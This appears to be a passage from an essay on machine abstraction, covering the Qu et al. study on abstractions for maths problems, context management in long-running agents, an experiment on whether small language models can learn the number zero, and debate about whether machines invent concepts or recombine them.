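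The results on exploration are more interesting. Solutions that followed different abstractions were less alike than solutions written without any, so the advice seems to have led the model to try more approaches. Qu and colleagues also compared models that could make the same number of attempts. With a moderate number, at least one attempt succeeded on 71 per cent of AIME problems with abstractions and 65 per cent without. With the largest number, the figures were 87 and 82 per cent. (The comparison seems to leave out the cost of writing the abstractions, though these are much shorter than the solutions.)

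The gap hardly closed as computation became plentiful, which suggests that abstractions are more than a substitute for computation. Abstractions from the small model also raised o4-mini's score from 80 to 86 per cent. Newer models have since outperformed all of these, and they may already think of the same approaches without a separate model to suggest them. Each abstraction was written for a single problem, so the study provides little evidence on whether a machine benefits from concepts it keeps and reuses.

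### Tasks longer than the context window

An AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, can fill even a very long context window with its own notes, results and mistakes. The simplest remedy is to replace the older part of this record with a summary. An agent can also hand part of the task to another copy of the model, which works in its own window and returns only the result. To study a very long text, an agent can split it into pieces and call the model on each one, and those calls can split their pieces further.

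These methods have the same advantages and drawbacks as hierarchies elsewhere. Delegating works well if the parts of the task hardly affect one another, like Simon's rooms with their insulating walls. A summary is useful only if whoever writes it can tell what will matter later. In case it leaves out something important, an agent can save the original in a file and note the file's location in the summary. The summary then works much like a chunk's label, which takes up little room but leads back to the details.

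Larger context windows mean that an agent less often has to split a text and summarize the pieces to make its work fit. One reason to do so even when the whole text fits is to reduce computation, because a standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one. A text of a million tokens takes about 500 billion comparisons in each attention head. Ten separate pieces of 100,000 tokens take about 50 billion in total, and reading ten summaries of 5,000 tokens each together adds only a little over one billion, so the number of comparisons falls by about nine-tenths.

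The other reason is interference from outdated information, which makes language models worse at recalling the latest version of a fact. The models with longer context windows were no less affected. A good summary removes the outdated versions but may also remove something the agent needs, so a larger window is better for a task such as finding one clause in a long contract.

The evidence here is indirect. The cleanest test would be to give an agent a long task that fits entirely in its context window, let it write summaries in half of the runs, and keep the total computation the same. If the summaries still helped, their benefit would not depend on a lack of space in the window.

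### Can a small language model discover zero?

All of these machines use abstractions that people already had, or ones very like them. It is harder to say whether a machine can form a concept that was absent from its training data. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested this with the number zero in *Nothing from Something*.

Researchers trained networks on 10,000 simple sums, such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10, and tested them on sums that involved zero, such as 3 − 3 = 0. In the training sums, zero appeared only as the last digit of an answer such as 10. Some networks had first learned English from web text stripped of mathematical symbols and nearly all numerals. The main networks were the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters.

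None of the networks learned to handle zero without examples, but a few examples made a large difference. When 64 of the 10,000 training sums involved zero, the network that knew English got more than 60 per cent of the test sums right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90 per cent. Networks that had not learned English needed about twice as many examples to do as well.

The researchers had expected language to help because some psychologists think children learn number concepts this way. On this theory, a child first learns "one, two, three" as a string of words with little meaning, then gradually connects the words to quantities. The experiment fits the theory loosely, but it doesn't show what the network learned from English. It might have connected zero with "nothing", or it might just have been better trained.

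People were slow to discover zero too. The Babylonians wrote numbers in base 60, so 61 was 1 1, and 3,601 was 1 0 1. They used a symbol to mark the empty place but didn't treat it as a number. The Indian mathematician Brahmagupta gave rules for zero as a number in 628, roughly 2,400 years after zero's Babylonian origins. Like the Babylonians, the networks had only been exposed to zero as a placeholder.

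The answers to the training sums, such as 10, 11 and 12, suggested that 0 comes just before 1. But none of them began with 0, so the networks may have failed partly because training taught them to avoid answers that do, including the right one.

When Zeng and colleagues left out each digit other than zero in turn, the network did best with those in the middle of the range and almost as badly with nine as with zero. In base 8, where the digits stop at seven, it did worst with zero and seven. The researchers suggest that the network can fill gaps between digits it has learned but does poorly outside their range. If so, its failure with zero would reflect poor extrapolation more than a special difficulty with the concept of nothing.

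Two openly available models with a billion parameters also failed. None of the models could write out its reasoning before answering, and all of them are tiny by current standards, so we can't infer from the study how today's best systems would do. Zero appears many times in those systems' training data, so researchers would need to train a large model without it or choose a concept that nobody has thought of yet.

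### Recombining old concepts or inventing new ones

According to Aenugu, machines have now solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics. She still considers it an open question whether language models can invent abstractions or only combine those they inherited from human mathematics. She points out that researchers such as Qu and colleagues produce abstractions of particular problems without asking whether they are new.

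The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that no mind could learn concepts more powerful than the ones it already has. He argued that learning a concept requires forming a hypothesis that contains it, which a person can't do if their existing concepts can't express it. If he was right, people also only recombine the concepts they have, so the complaint that machines do this doesn't identify a weakness specific to machines.

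The history of mathematics suggests that the distinction is less sharp than it sounds. Joseph Fourier wanted to solve an equation for heat flow that other mathematicians could solve only in simple cases, such as sine waves. He wrote more complicated functions as sums of sine waves. Each part of this was familiar, but the combination became a new way to study many kinds of problems. Group theory began partly because nobody could find a general formula for solving fifth-degree equations. Mathematicians turned to the ways of rearranging an equation's solutions that leave the relations among them unchanged. They could already describe rearrangements, but treating a whole set of them as one object was new, and it became the basis for the study of symmetry.

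Whether a concept makes other problems easier is probably a more useful question than whether it is built from existing ideas. In Aenugu's theory, an abstraction has lasting value if it lowers the average effort of solving a range of problems. A solution to a famous problem doesn't pass this test by itself, because a correct proof may only combine known methods in long and ingenious ways. Someone would have to check whether the proof contains a new definition, and whether that definition helps with problems that have little to do with the original one.

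Researchers found new chess concepts in AlphaZero, which shows that a machine can form concepts people lack, at least in a game with fixed rules. Mathematics has no fixed set of positions on which to try out a concept, and other people may take years to find a use for it. A faster test would be to train a model only on mathematics written before group theory, give it the problem of solving fifth-degree equations, and see whether it finds something like a group and uses it elsewhere. The experiment with zero is a small version of this test.

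Aenugu suspects that larger models will not be enough and that machines may need a new design, perhaps with something like boredom or frustration. Sutton's history is a reason for caution, since researchers have often wrongly believed that machines needed to resemble people in some respect. But his examples are winning games and recognizing speech or images, where researchers had already decided what counted as success.

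### What a machine needs and what its readers need

A machine may not need an abstraction that people need to follow its work. Suppose a computer finds a proof of 6,000 small steps. It can check them all in moments, but a person who spends a minute on each step needs 100 hours. If the proof consists of 40 lemmas (intermediate results) of 150 steps each, the person can let the computer check each lemma and concentrate on how the 40 results fit together. The computer doesn't need the lemmas to check the proof, although it may have needed them to find it.

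This question is part of a current debate among mathematicians. Aenugu mentions a letter signed by Fields Medal winners, *A severe misalignment of AI in mathematics*, which stresses how a solution is reached over the solution itself. She wants proofs that "an inspired high school student" could understand, and thinks solutions people can follow will also tend to be efficient and reusable.

Abstractions that help machines may often help people too, because a short explanation that covers many cases is useful to any reader with limited time. But a concept can be efficient for a machine that compares thousands of quantities at once and still be too complicated for a person who can keep track of only four.

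Researchers could test whether a machine needs an abstraction for its own work by removing it and seeing whether the machine does worse with the same amount of computation. They could test whether people need the abstraction by explaining it to them and seeing whether they solve more problems, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's concepts. The advice in Qu and colleagues' study was in English, which suited models that had learned from human text. If the two models did equally well by exchanging lists of numbers, the solver would still be using the abstractions, but only people would need them written in English.

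A machine that solves a Rubik's cube by looking up a 20-move solution in a table doesn't need the idea of a completed side, but it would need that idea to teach a person.
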